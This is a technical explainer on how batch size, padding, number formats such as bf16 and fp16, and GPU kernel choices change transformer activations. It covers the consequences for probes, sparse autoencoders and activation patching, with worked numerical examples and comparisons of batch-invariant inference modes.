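# How batching, padding and bf16 rounding change transformer activations, and what this does to interpretability results

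## Number formats, rounding and hidden activations

Interpretability research on language models studies activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, which causes small errors that depend partly on the number format and on how many other texts are processed at the same time. The same model can therefore produce slightly different activations for a sentence when it is processed with fifteen other sentences instead of three. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, made this comparison on three open models. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, almost none of the vectors at the end of the prompt were identical bit for bit.

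These changes matter to anyone who trains a classifier on a model's activations. The training data usually come from a single pass over a dataset, with one batch size and one number format. Companies now run such classifiers in deployment to monitor for misuse, where the serving software batches requests as they arrive, often in a different format. The operator wants to know whether the monitor would still flag the same message if it were batched with different requests. Similarly, a researcher who finds a small difference between two experimental conditions wants to know whether it comes from the model or from how the software arranged the batches.

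### What a transformer computes, and what researchers read from it

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers called blocks. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Each block computes an update from the token's current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, which it draws on in a step called attention, and adds the update to the current vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one block is an activation, and most interpretability tools take activations as their input.

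Graphics processors (GPUs) work fastest on many texts at once, so the software stacks several texts as the rows of a batch. The rows must be the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. Khatri padded every text on the left to 128 tokens, which puts the last real token of each row in the final column. An attention mask marks the padding so that it gets no weight when the model computes attention for real tokens. If the mask is wrong or missing, the padding changes the activations of real tokens. This is a bug that a more precise number format would not fix.

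During prefill, a model processes the whole prompt in one pass. Two runs on the same prompt process the same text at this stage. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. It picks a token, appends it to the text, computes the activations at that new position and picks again. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and from then on the two runs process different texts.

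A probe is a small classifier that uses an activation to predict something about the text or the model's state, such as whether a message is spam. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the directions in the dictionary features, and most features have a coefficient of exactly zero for any one token. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and token, and measures how much the output changes.

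### Floating-point numbers

Computers store such quantities as floating-point numbers, which have three fields. The sign takes one bit, the exponent sets the scale as a power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

*Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter of NVIDIA's programming guide, uses −192 as an example, which is −1 × 1.5 × 2⁷. The mantissa's leading 1 needs no storage, so seven stored mantissa bits give seven binary digits after the point. Extra exponent bits widen a format's range, and extra mantissa bits reduce the gaps between the values it can represent.

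| Format | Exponent bits | Stored mantissa bits | Largest value | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | about 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012 |

bf16 is fp32 with the last 16 mantissa bits cut off, as *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) puts it. It gives up precision and keeps the range. That trade suits neural networks: in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), researchers at Intel and Facebook matched fp32 training results with bf16 without retuning anything, whereas fp16, with its narrower range, needs adjustments. The gain is speed and memory. NVIDIA puts 16-bit matrix arithmetic on its A100 chip at sixteen times the rate of ordinary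 fp32.

fp16 has finer steps than bf16 but a low ceiling. A result well past 65,504 becomes infinity, and further arithmetic on infinities can give NaN ("not a number"), which turns every later result that depends on it into NaN too. Khatri ran into this with Google's Gemma-3-4B. In fp16, every activation recorded at the halfway point of the network or deeper was NaN, and he discarded the whole configuration. Rounding had nothing to do with it; the format simply could not represent the values.

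TF32 is used for computation, not storage. The GPU rounds fp32 inputs to 10 mantissa bits just before a matrix product, multiplies them without further loss and adds up the products in fp32. A run that a paper describes as fp32 may therefore have computed its matrix products from inputs with only 10 mantissa bits. According to NVIDIA's post on the format, PyTorch began enabling TF32 by default on the A100 in version 1.7. PyTorch's current documentation, *Numerical accuracy* (2026), lists TF32 as off by default for matrix products and on for convolutions.

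A ULP (unit in the last place) is the gap between one representable number and the next. Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision* reproduces a formal definition: if x lies between two consecutive floating-point numbers a and b, then ulp(x) = |b − a|. The gap doubles at every power of two, because the same 128 mantissa patterns of bf16 must cover an interval twice as long. It is 0.0156 between 2 and 4, 0.25 between 32 and 64, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) lists these values as maximum roundoff errors, but rounding to the nearest number gives an error of at most half a gap. For bf16, this is at most about 0.4 percent of the number itself, except extremely close to zero.

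An error of that size can still matter when a steep function follows. Zoph and colleagues apply a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, to ten scores of 128 and one of 128.5. bf16 cannot represent 128.5 and rounds it to 128, so the probability of the top option drops from 0.142 to 0.091, the same as the others.

### Why the order of a sum matters

In ordinary arithmetic (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). With rounding after each step this no longer holds. Between 256 and 512 the bf16 gap is 2, so the format can hold only the even integers there. Take 256 + 1 + 1:

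- From the left, 256 + 1 is 257, exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, which is 256. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256.
- With the two ones first, 256 + (1 + 1) is 256 + 2, and the result is 258.

In bf16, the order of addition can also change the sum when some of the numbers are small. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just over half the bf16 gap above 1, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1.0 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1.0. In fp32, both orders give the same bits for these three numbers, but order can still matter for others. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, for example, it changes the last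 bits of the fp32 sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders.

Matrix products in a transformer are made up of dot products, each of which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, often thousands of them. NVIDIA shows that even a dot product of four pairs can be computed in several ways. A program can add the products one after another, or add the first two and the last two and then combine the two sums. It can also fuse each multiplication with the addition that follows, so that it rounds once instead of twice. All of these methods comply with the standard for floating-point arithmetic, but they can give different last digits. The kernel, the GPU program that carries out an operation, determines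 which method is used, and the software often picks the kernel according to the shape of its input. The number of rows in a batch can therefore affect the result for a single row, in which case the computation lacks what Thinking Machines call batch invariance. These differences need not involve chance, because the same additions in the same order, with the same rounding, give the same bits.

The sum 256 + 1 + 1 is a little misleading about GPUs, though, because most kernels do not round to bf16 after each addition. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) describes bf16 units as taking 16-bit inputs, adding up their products in 32 bits and rounding once, when they write out the result. Google's TPU chips also multiply in bf16 and accumulate in fp32, according to Zoph and colleagues. A kernel that works this way would get 258 in either order.

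PyTorch, however, allows some GPUs to reduce a few intermediate sums to 16 bits for speed, and this setting is on by default for bf16. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, a study of the units that do the matrix arithmetic, quotes the official hardware documentation, which guarantees at least single precision for sums with an fp32 output but leaves the accumulation order and rounding unspecified.

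The order of summation can change a bf16 activation even when the sums run in fp32, because the result is then rounded to bf16. Near 257, neighboring fp32 values are about 0.00003 apart, while neighboring bf16 values are 2 apart. Suppose one order gives exactly 257 and another gives the next fp32 value, 257.00003. The kernel writes the first as 256 and the second as 258, which makes the difference 65,536 times as large. If results fall evenly between the bf16 values, a difference of one fp32 step crosses a rounding boundary only about once in 65,536 cases. But a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B writes many millions of numbers in one pass over a text of 128 tokens, so some of them will cross, and every later operation that reads those numbers starts from different inputs.

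Each block adds its update to the residual stream, and if the software keeps the stream in bf16, the result of every addition is rounded. A coordinate at 256 therefore stays at 256 when a block adds 1 to it. Residual streams contain a few very large values, as Khatri notes from earlier work, and small updates to those coordinates can be lost to rounding.

### Measuring the distance between two activations

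Suppose two runs on the same text give the activations a and b. The relative L2 distance between them is the length of their difference divided by the length of the first:

relative L2 distance = ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖

where the length ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Take a vector with three coordinates in place of several thousand, a = (3, 4, 12), whose length is 13. Let the second run come out one bf16 step higher in the first coordinate and one step lower in the third, so that b = (3.015625, 4, 11.9375). The difference is (−0.015625, 0, 0.0625) and its length is about 0.0644. Divided by 13, that gives a relative L2 distance of about 0.005, or half a percent.

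The ULP distance instead counts the steps between adjacent representable numbers needed to get from one value to the other. In the example, the coordinates differ by 1, 0 and 1 bf16 steps, with a median of 1. The ULP distance treats the two changes as equal, but one step at 12 is four times as wide as one step at 3, so the third coordinate accounts for 94 percent of the squared L2 difference. A few large coordinates can therefore dominate the relative L2 distance of a real activation.

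ULP distance has its own weakness near zero, where representable numbers are very close together. The values 0.001 and −0.001 differ by only 0.002 but are about 30,000 bf16 steps apart. Khatri reports the median over coordinates, which a few such cases cannot distort.

His counts also need converting before they can be compared with the example, because he stored all activations as fp32 and counted in fp32 steps. Storing them this way neither loses nor adds precision, since a bf16 value saved as fp32 is the same value with 16 zero bits on the end. For values with the same exponent, one bf16 step is 2¹⁶ = 65,536 fp32 steps and one fp16 step is 2¹³ = 8,192 fp32 steps, so a reported distance of 131,072 means two steps in bf16 but sixteen in fp16.

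## Why the same input gives different activations in a different batch

Accuracy is how close a result is to what exact arithmetic would give. A computation is run-to-run deterministic if the same program gives the same bits every time it runs on the same input in the same shape. A deterministic computation can still be inaccurate, and it can still give a text different activations in a different batch. Anyone who trains a probe at one batch size and uses it at another also needs batch invariance, which means that the other rows in the batch have no effect on a row's result.

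Thinking Machines test determinism by multiplying two random 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in bf16 on a GPU, then repeating the multiplication a thousand times. Every repeat matches the first result in every entry. To test batch invariance, they multiply a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix and keep the first row of the output. Then they multiply only the first row of the first matrix by the same second matrix. Both computations should give the same 4,096 numbers, but the largest difference between them is 1,669.25. Running the script again gives the same difference, so the product is deterministic but not batch-invariant.

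The difference is so large because of the inputs, which rise evenly from −1,000 to 1,000 in this fp32 test. If a kernel adds the terms in order, the running total climbs to about a billion before later terms bring it back below two million. Near a billion, neighboring fp32 values are 64 apart, so thousands of additions can leave an error in the hundreds or more, and its exact size depends on the order. Neither script measures accuracy, which would require comparing both results with the same product in a finer format such as 64-bit floating point.

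PyTorch, the library Khatri used to run his models, does not guarantee batch invariance. In its documentation's example, A and B are stacks of matrices, and the first matrix in their product, (A@B)[0], need not equal A[0]@B[0] bit for bit. PyTorch usually computes the whole batch together because this is faster than multiplying one pair at a time, and the mathematical libraries it calls can then give slightly different results.

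### Random thread order or changing batch shapes?

A common explanation for these differences is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. Suppose 100 cores must each add a number to a shared total. An operation called an atomic add ensures that every number is included, but each core adds its number whenever it finishes, so the order and the rounding vary from run to run. Some kernels do work this way. Thinking Machines gives two examples, PyTorch's scatter_add and FlashAttention's backward pass, which is needed only for training.

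But they argue that this does not explain what happens when a model reads or generates text. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough rows to give each core its own, so cores don't need to add to the same total. Where a kernel does split one row among several cores, it can combine their partial sums in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. The thousand identical matrix products are consistent with this, since the GPU computed them with many threads running at once.

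On a server, the shape of the batch varies with traffic. The server would return the same bits if the same requests arrived in the same arrangement, but a user controls only one of those requests, so the output looks random to them. The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the kernels. With kernels that sum in the same order at every batch size, 1,000 completions of one prompt were all identical, whereas the standard kernels had produced 80 different ones. In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with standard kernels and one with batch-invariant kernels. The result was the same for all three attention kernels tested.

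A researcher who extracts activations offline controls the batches, so rerunning the same script on the same machine should normally give the same activations. A new batch size can change them, and so can smaller edits. For example, a set of 1,066 sentences, the size of one of Khatri's test sets, makes 66 batches of sixteen and a last batch of ten. The computation for those ten sentences has a different shape from the rest. Removing a few sentences from the start of the file puts a different group in the short batch.

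### How the shape of a batch changes a sum

A kernel is fast only if it keeps all of the GPU's cores busy, and this affects the order in which it adds numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores and a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, each core adds up half of it, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each core adds up whole rows, and this row's total is ((a + b) + c) + d.

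If the four numbers are 256, 1, 1 and 1, and the kernel rounds to bf16 after every addition, the row sums to 258 when processed alone and to 256 in a batch of four. The exact sum is 259, which would round to 260, so both results are inaccurate even though the kernel is deterministic at each batch size.

In a transformer's forward pass, RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention each add up many numbers, and the batch can change the order in which they are added. The remaining operations work on each number separately, so they have no summing order to change.

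### RMSNorm

RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its coordinates have a typical size of one. Transformer blocks apply it before their main steps. It squares the coordinates, averages the squares and divides each coordinate by the square root of that average:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of all xⱼ²)

where w is a list of learned weights. The average is a sum over thousands of squares.

The standard kernel gives each row, which is one token's vector, to one core. Four texts of 128 tokens make 512 rows. If there are more rows than cores, each core processes several rows in turn and always adds up a row in the same order, so the batch can grow from 200 rows to 2,000 without changing any result. If there are fewer rows than cores, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores, which changes the order of addition. This is most likely during decode, when each text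 contributes only its newest token and a batch of four texts has four rows.

A batch-invariant kernel can leave every row unsplit. Some cores are then idle in small batches, but small batches finish quickly. Or it can split every row the same way at every batch size, which adds unnecessary work in large batches.

### Matrix multiplication

The kernel for a matrix product divides the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which computes all the dot products in it from start to finish. If the tile size stays the same, adding rows only adds tiles.

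A small output may have too few tiles to keep every core of a modern GPU busy. Thinking Machines give the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 output, which makes only 64 tiles of 128 × 128. The kernel can then split each dot product into pieces, sum the pieces on different cores and add the partial sums together at the end. Engineers call this split-K because K usually stands for the length of the dot product.

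The batch size also affects which instructions the kernel uses. The GPU's matrix units have instructions for blocks of several sizes, and each may add its products in a different order. An instruction for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so the software picks a smaller one. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix units. This may be why the single row in the slice test gave a different result.

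Thinking Machines keeps the order fixed by compiling one configuration and using it for every shape. In their test, this was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's own library, and the slowdown was larger at very small batch sizes.

Split-K can have a larger effect in bf16 because PyTorch by default lets some GPUs round a few partial sums to 16 bits. Suppose the two halves of a dot product are 257 and 1. If the partial sums stay in fp32, the kernel adds them and writes 258. If the kernel first rounds them to bf16, 257 becomes 256, and 256 + 1 is 257, which rounds to 256 again. This result is one bf16 step away from the unsplit one, although the fp32 total was not close to a rounding boundary.

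Setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction` to `False` keeps the partial sums in fp32 but still allows split-K. Setting it to `(False, False)` also disables split-K. Even this does not guarantee batch invariance, because the tile size and the instruction can still change with the batch.

### Attention

Attention sums over tokens as well as coordinates. For each token, the kernel scores a query vector against the key vectors of that token and the earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. The software stores keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

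During prefill there are many queries, so each core can take some of them and go through all the keys and values in order. During decode each text has only one query, so in a small batch most cores would be idle. The kernel therefore divides the cached tokens among several cores and combines their partial results, a method known as split-KV. It usually sets the number of pieces so that there is enough work to fill the GPU. With 1,000 cached tokens and four pieces, each core gets 250 tokens. In a fuller batch, the same 1,000 tokens might be split into two pieces of 500.

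Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, a text of 1,000 tokens always makes three full pieces and one of 232, whatever else is in the batch. Not splitting the text would also keep the order of additions the same, but a long text would be slow to process because too few cores could work on it.

Servers often process long prompts in chunks too, and where a chunk ends can depend on other people's prompts. LMSYS, the group behind the serving engine SGLang, describes a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time and adds up attention in pieces of 2,048. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts are waiting. The first leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, which is one full piece and 144 tokens of the next. The second prompt is cut there only because the first is 6,000 tokens long. In its deterministic mode, SGLang ends the chunk after the full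 piece and leaves the rest for the next round.

A cache can also change the grouping. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. A text with 80 cached and 48 new tokens needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens need four. Thinking Machines solves this by adding the new keys and values to the cache before the kernel runs, so the kernel always reads all tokens in the same layout.

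*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model groups its keys differently when it reads 100 tokens and generates 50 than when it reads all 150 as a prompt. A researcher who saves a model's answers and later runs them through the model in one pass may therefore get slightly different activations from those the model had while generating them.

### Choosing kernels and fixing shapes

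Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, activations can change with the batch when the software picks different kernels for different batches, because two batch-invariant kernels may give different results for the same input. Xin and colleagues found that serving engines switch kernels this way for attention, for expert layers and for the step that adds up results from several GPUs. In one of their tests, two tile widths for the same attention kernel gave different bits for 31 of 32 output log-probabilities. In another, 18 configurations for the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B gave exactly the same results as the one that SGLang uses in its deterministic mode. They could not tell from the source code which kernels would agree.

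Standard kernels can also give the same activations at different batch sizes. Khatri found that at least 99.9 percent of the fp32 prompt activations of Llama and Qwen were bitwise identical when he changed the batch size, but those of Gemma were not. He ran Gemma on a different GPU, so either the model or the hardware could explain the difference. Either way, the Gemma result shows that fp32 alone does not guarantee batch invariance.

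Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold the batch shape constant instead. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning that in a batch of a given shape, a row gets the same result in any slot. Their system processes each prompt alone during prefill and pads every decode batch to the same number of rows. They list two exceptions to position invariance, which are attention with split-KV and a common method of adding up results across GPUs. They turn off split-KV during decode and replace the other method with one that adds in a fixed order.

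### Speed and current support

Estimates of the overhead of batch-invariant kernels vary widely. Several come from papers that propose a faster alternative, including *CoRun*, *Detent* and *BlockLock* (2026). Most measurements use the batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving language models.

| Source | What it compares with standard kernels | Slowdown |
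|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests | 26 s to 42 s (55 s before improvements to attention) |
| LMSYS | SGLang with Qwen3-8B, two attention kernels | 24 to 46 percent, 34 percent on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decode step for 32 requests | 19.4 ms to 88.4 ms |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's mode, two larger models on several GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per output token |
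| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's mode, the same two models | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per output token |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM's mode with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | more than 2 times the latency |

Some of the largest figures from Xin and colleagues include time spent in a queue that kept growing because requests arrived faster than the slow mode could process them. The number of GPUs and the type of work also matter. In a decode step of Qwen3-235B-A22B, Zhao and colleagues found that each of four groups of matrix products took 9 to 19 ms longer with batch-invariant kernels. Attention took 14 ms longer, and RMSNorm only 0.2 ms. Some individual matrix products with long sums took up to 36 times as long, far more than the 20 percent loss that Thinking Machines measured.

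The alternatives have less overhead in their developers' own tests. Zhao and colleagues brought the decode step down to 32.6 ms. Xin and colleagues fix the choice of kernels in advance and report 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency. *BlockLock* fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5.4 to 6.9 percent. On shared servers, a single request that needs reproducible output can force the whole batch onto the slower kernels, which reduced throughput by 56 percent in an example from *LLM-42* (2026). These slowdowns matter less to a researcher who extracts activations once and can wait twice as long.

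vLLM still labels its mode as beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation page for the feature, explains that users turn it on by setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1. It works on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher, which includes both GPUs that Khatri used, and on some AMD and Intel hardware. Originally, vLLM required capability 9.0, the generation of the H100. The list of tested models includes the Llama 3.1 series and Qwen3-8B but not Gemma 3. For models spread over several GPUs, the mode also fixes the order in which their results are added, although it does not yet support some unusual tensor sizes.

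In SGLang, the option is `--enable-deterministic-inference`. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, it works with several attention kernels, but SGLang cannot reuse cached prompt prefixes when the kernel is FlashInfer. The first version of the option, in September 2025, did not support mixture-of-experts models, but the current documentation includes an example that runs one.

Researchers who run models directly in PyTorch can also use Thinking Machines' published kernel library, which replaces most of the relevant PyTorch operations.

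### From a tiny fp32 difference to a bf16 difference

When Khatri changed only the batch size for Gemma, the median relative L2 distance at the end of the prompt was about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in fp32 and 4.9 × 10⁻³ in bf16. The bf16 distance is roughly 10,000 times as large, even though most kernels do their additions in fp32 in both cases.

The difference starts to grow when a kernel rounds its fp32 result to bf16. A shift of one fp32 step has a one in 65,536 chance of crossing a rounding boundary. A new summing order can shift a long sum by tens of fp32 steps, which raises the chance to something like one in two thousand. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, one or two would then differ by a full bf16 step, and the others would be identical.

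The next matrix product computes each output from all 4,096 coordinates, so a change in one coordinate shifts every output slightly. A rough estimate of how fast the differences spread assumes that the coordinates have similar sizes, the weights are random and one bf16 step is half a percent of a value. If one coordinate changes by one step, the relative L2 distance between the original and changed vectors is 0.5 percent divided by √4,096, or about 0.008 percent. Each output shifts by about that fraction of its size, which is 1/64 of a bf16 step. About one output in 64 therefore crosses a rounding boundary, so about 64 coordinates now differ instead of one.

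Under these assumptions, each further product replaces the share of changed coordinates with its square root, so the share goes from 1/64 to 1/8, then to about a third, then to more than half. After a few products, almost every coordinate has changed by about one step. The rapid growth then stops, because rounding magnifies only differences smaller than a step. The estimate ignores the residual stream and the nonlinear parts of a block, but it fits Khatri's finding that the differences are already close to their later size after the third block, the earliest he recorded.

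### Where the rounding takes place

*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai et al., 2026) examined the instructions an A100 GPU executes when running a model in bf16. In the matrix-product kernels, 93 to 98 percent of the arithmetic instructions took bf16 inputs and summed the products in fp32. Most of the other important kernels also did their arithmetic in fp32. Even PyTorch's basic code for adding two bf16 numbers converts them to fp32 first, then converts the sum back to bf16.

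They then measured how much error comes from the arithmetic inside a kernel and how much from rounding its inputs and outputs. They recorded the inputs to each operation at 1,024 token positions in an fp32 run, then recomputed each operation both with the ordinary bf16 kernel and with fp32 arithmetic on inputs and outputs rounded to bf16. For matrix products, RMSNorm and almost every other operation, rounding the inputs and outputs accounted for nearly all of the error. The error therefore arises mainly at kernel boundaries, where one kernel writes its results to memory in bf16 for the next one to read.

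Attention was the exception, because its kernel combines several steps and rounds some of the results in between. One of vLLM's attention kernels, written in the GPU language Triton, also uses TF32 by default for its matrix products, even in a run set to fp32. A researcher who wants an fp32 reference run with this kernel has to request full precision explicitly.

A kernel that always adds in the same order makes the same rounding errors in every batch. Batch-invariant kernels work this way, so they give identical results even though they still round to bf16 at every kernel boundary. When the order of addition in a matrix product does change, rounding hides the difference in most coordinates, but not all. Zhu and colleagues conclude that irreproducible results are strictly a problem of rounding at kernel boundaries, and that in matrix products this rounding completely absorbs differences in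 the order of addition. But their experiment measured the distance from an fp32 reference, which shows how accurate the results are, not whether they stay the same across batches.

Fixing the order of operations removes the difference between batches, while using a more precise format makes it smaller. Zhu and colleagues focus mainly on running the same model on different types of GPU, where keeping the order fixed is much harder.

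### Seeds and deterministic mode

Setting a seed fixes the random numbers a program draws. Computing the activations for a prompt normally involves no random numbers, so the seed does not affect them. The seed matters when a model samples its next token at random. Even then, ordinary PyTorch sampling can depend on the batch, so SGLang added a sampling function that makes the same choice when the seed and model output are the same.

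PyTorch's deterministic mode makes it use algorithms that give the same result each time they run on the same input, which removes the randomness that atomic adds can cause. But the software still chooses tile sizes and splits according to the shape of the batch, so it may choose differently when the shape changes. Khatri used a fixed seed, deterministic PyTorch algorithms and a fixed workspace for NVIDIA's matrix library in all his runs, and his bf16 activations still changed with the batch size.

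The term "deterministic mode" is confusing because SGLang's version includes batch-invariant kernels, while others may not. If researchers report only that they turned on deterministic mode, readers cannot tell whether the results would be the same at another batch size.

### When the content of other texts matters

The content of the other texts in a batch can matter too, not just their number and length. In 8-bit formats such as FP8, the software scales the activations so that the largest one fits into the format's narrow range. If it uses a single scale for the whole batch, a large value in one text changes how the software rounds the activations of all the others. Xin and colleagues write that batch-invariant FP8 serving needs a separate scale for each token or a scale fixed in advance.

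In mixture-of-experts models, the other inputs in a batch can change a token's activations much more than rounding does. These models replace part of a block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens each expert can process in one batch. Once an expert reaches this limit, further tokens skip it and don't receive its update to the residual stream.

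Suppose a batch has 512 tokens and eight experts, and the router sends each token to one expert. An even split would give each expert 64 tokens, and a limit 25 percent higher would be 80. If the router picks the same expert for 90 tokens, ten of them miss that expert's update. Whether a particular token is among the ten can depend on what the other texts in the batch are about. Neither exact arithmetic nor batch-invariant kernels would prevent this. Xin and colleagues explicitly assume, in the guarantee they give for their system, that each output is mathematically a function of its own input alone, and a capacity limit breaks that assumption.

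Some mixture-of-experts models don't have this problem. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in vLLM and SGLang with batch-invariant kernels, and its outputs stayed bit-for-bit identical when they changed the other requests in the batch. This would be very unlikely if either engine dropped tokens at a capacity limit. Researchers who use other code can check for dropped tokens by running the same input in two different batches in fp32, where rounding differences are thousands of times smaller but the effect of a dropped token is just as large.

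## What padding changes, and how to tell rounding from a masking error

If the software handles padding correctly, padding changes a text's activations only through rounding. Other differences can arise if the software uses the wrong mask or gives tokens the wrong position indices, or if the researcher reads the wrong column. Both rounding and these errors can first appear as small, unexplained differences between a padded and an unpadded run.

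### Why a masked token has no weight

If a token's query has the score sⱼ against token j, the softmax in attention gives token j the weight

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

and the output is Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is token j's value vector. The mask adds −∞, or the most negative number the format can hold, to the score of every padding token. Since exp(−∞) is zero, padding adds nothing to either half of the fraction, and the real tokens keep the weights they would have without it.

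Suppose three real tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and a masked padding token leaves them exactly as they are. An unmasked padding token with a score of 1 would get a weight of 0.197 and reduce the first token's weight to 0.534. Eight such tokens would get 66 percent of the total weight.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) shows that if no value vector is longer than C, unmasked padding moves the output of one attention operation by at most 2C times the share of the attention weight that the padding receives. A few padding tokens with low attention scores may therefore do little harm.

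The other operations in a standard block process each token separately, so padding cannot affect real tokens through them. Models that mix tokens in other ways need other safeguards. Mamba models, for example, carry a running state from token to token and combine neighboring tokens in a convolution. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) reports that the model's code sets the hidden states of left padding to zero before and after the convolution.

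### Position indices and padding side

A transformer also uses each token's position in the text, which left padding can shift. If a text of five tokens is padded on the left to eight, it occupies columns 3 to 7. If the software uses column numbers as positions, the tokens get positions 3 to 7 instead of 0 to 4. Taking a running sum of the mask and subtracting one counts only the real tokens, so they get positions 0 to 4 at any padded width.

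The difference matters most in models such as GPT-2, which learn a separate vector for each position and add it to the token's vector. With column numbering, left padding changes what such a model receives as input. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) tested this by changing the padded width while keeping the classifier and text fixed. In left-padded GPT-2 classifiers, 20.1 percent of 176,778 predicted labels changed. None changed in right-padded BERT models, which also learn a vector for each position, because padding after the text does not change the text's positions.

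The researchers then trained GPT-2 classifiers that number positions by counting only real tokens, and no label changed in 25,986 comparisons. When they switched the same classifiers back to column numbering, 5,769 labels changed, so the numbering was the cause. But changing the numbering rule after training can harm a model. When the researchers took fifteen pretrained GPT-2 models fine-tuned with column numbering and counted only real tokens at inference, only one label changed in 29,463 comparisons, but five of the models began predicting the same class for every text.

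Llama, Qwen and many other current models use rotary embeddings instead. These rotate each pair of coordinates in the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. With a query q at position m, a key k at position n and R(a) for a rotation by angle a, the score is

R(mθ)q · R(nθ)k = q · R((n − m)θ)k

The right side depends only on the distance n − m, so if padding adds the same number to both positions, the added number cancels out. The labels assigned by left-padded Qwen3 classifiers did not change in 29,463 of Kasa and colleagues' comparisons.

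In a computer the shift does not cancel exactly, because the software rotates and rounds each vector before it multiplies them. For q = k = (1, 0) and θ = 1, with the query at position 1 and the key at position 0, the exact score is cos 1, or 0.5403. Shifting both by one gives cos 2 · cos 1 + sin 2 · sin 1, which is the same number. But if the software rounds the rotated coordinates to bf16 and adds up the products in fp32, it gets 0.5391 before the shift and 0.5401 after it.

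*When Precision Meets Position* (2024) reports that adding a constant to every position changed Llama-2-7B's attention scores in bf16. Most of the discrepancy came from the first token of the text. Counting only real tokens when assigning positions prevents padding from shifting them, and so avoids the rounding differences that the shift causes.

### Rounding differences from the extra rows

Even when the mask and positions are correct, padding adds rows to every matrix product, which may change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. In *Inconsistent Output for Identical Inputs When Using Linear Projection*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user applied one bf16 projection to 10 tokens, and then to 41 tokens that began with the same 10. The outputs for those 10 tokens differed slightly. A projection multiplies each token's vector by the same matrix and doesn't use a mask, positions or other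 tokens, so the difference must come from rounding. When the shorter input had 35 tokens instead of 10, the difference disappeared.

The user also compared the first layer's attention outputs for the inputs of 35 and 41 tokens. They were identical for the first fifteen tokens and differed from the sixteenth on. This would fit a kernel that processes tokens in blocks, but nobody in the thread checked which kernel ran. Neither PyTorch's deterministic mode nor turning off TF32 and 16-bit partial sums removed the difference. Another user reproduced the effect with a layer of random weights, which gave slightly different results for 54 rows when they were part of a batch of 128. The largest difference was 0.0020, which is one bf16 step for a number between 0.25 and 0.5. The effect also occurred on a CPU.

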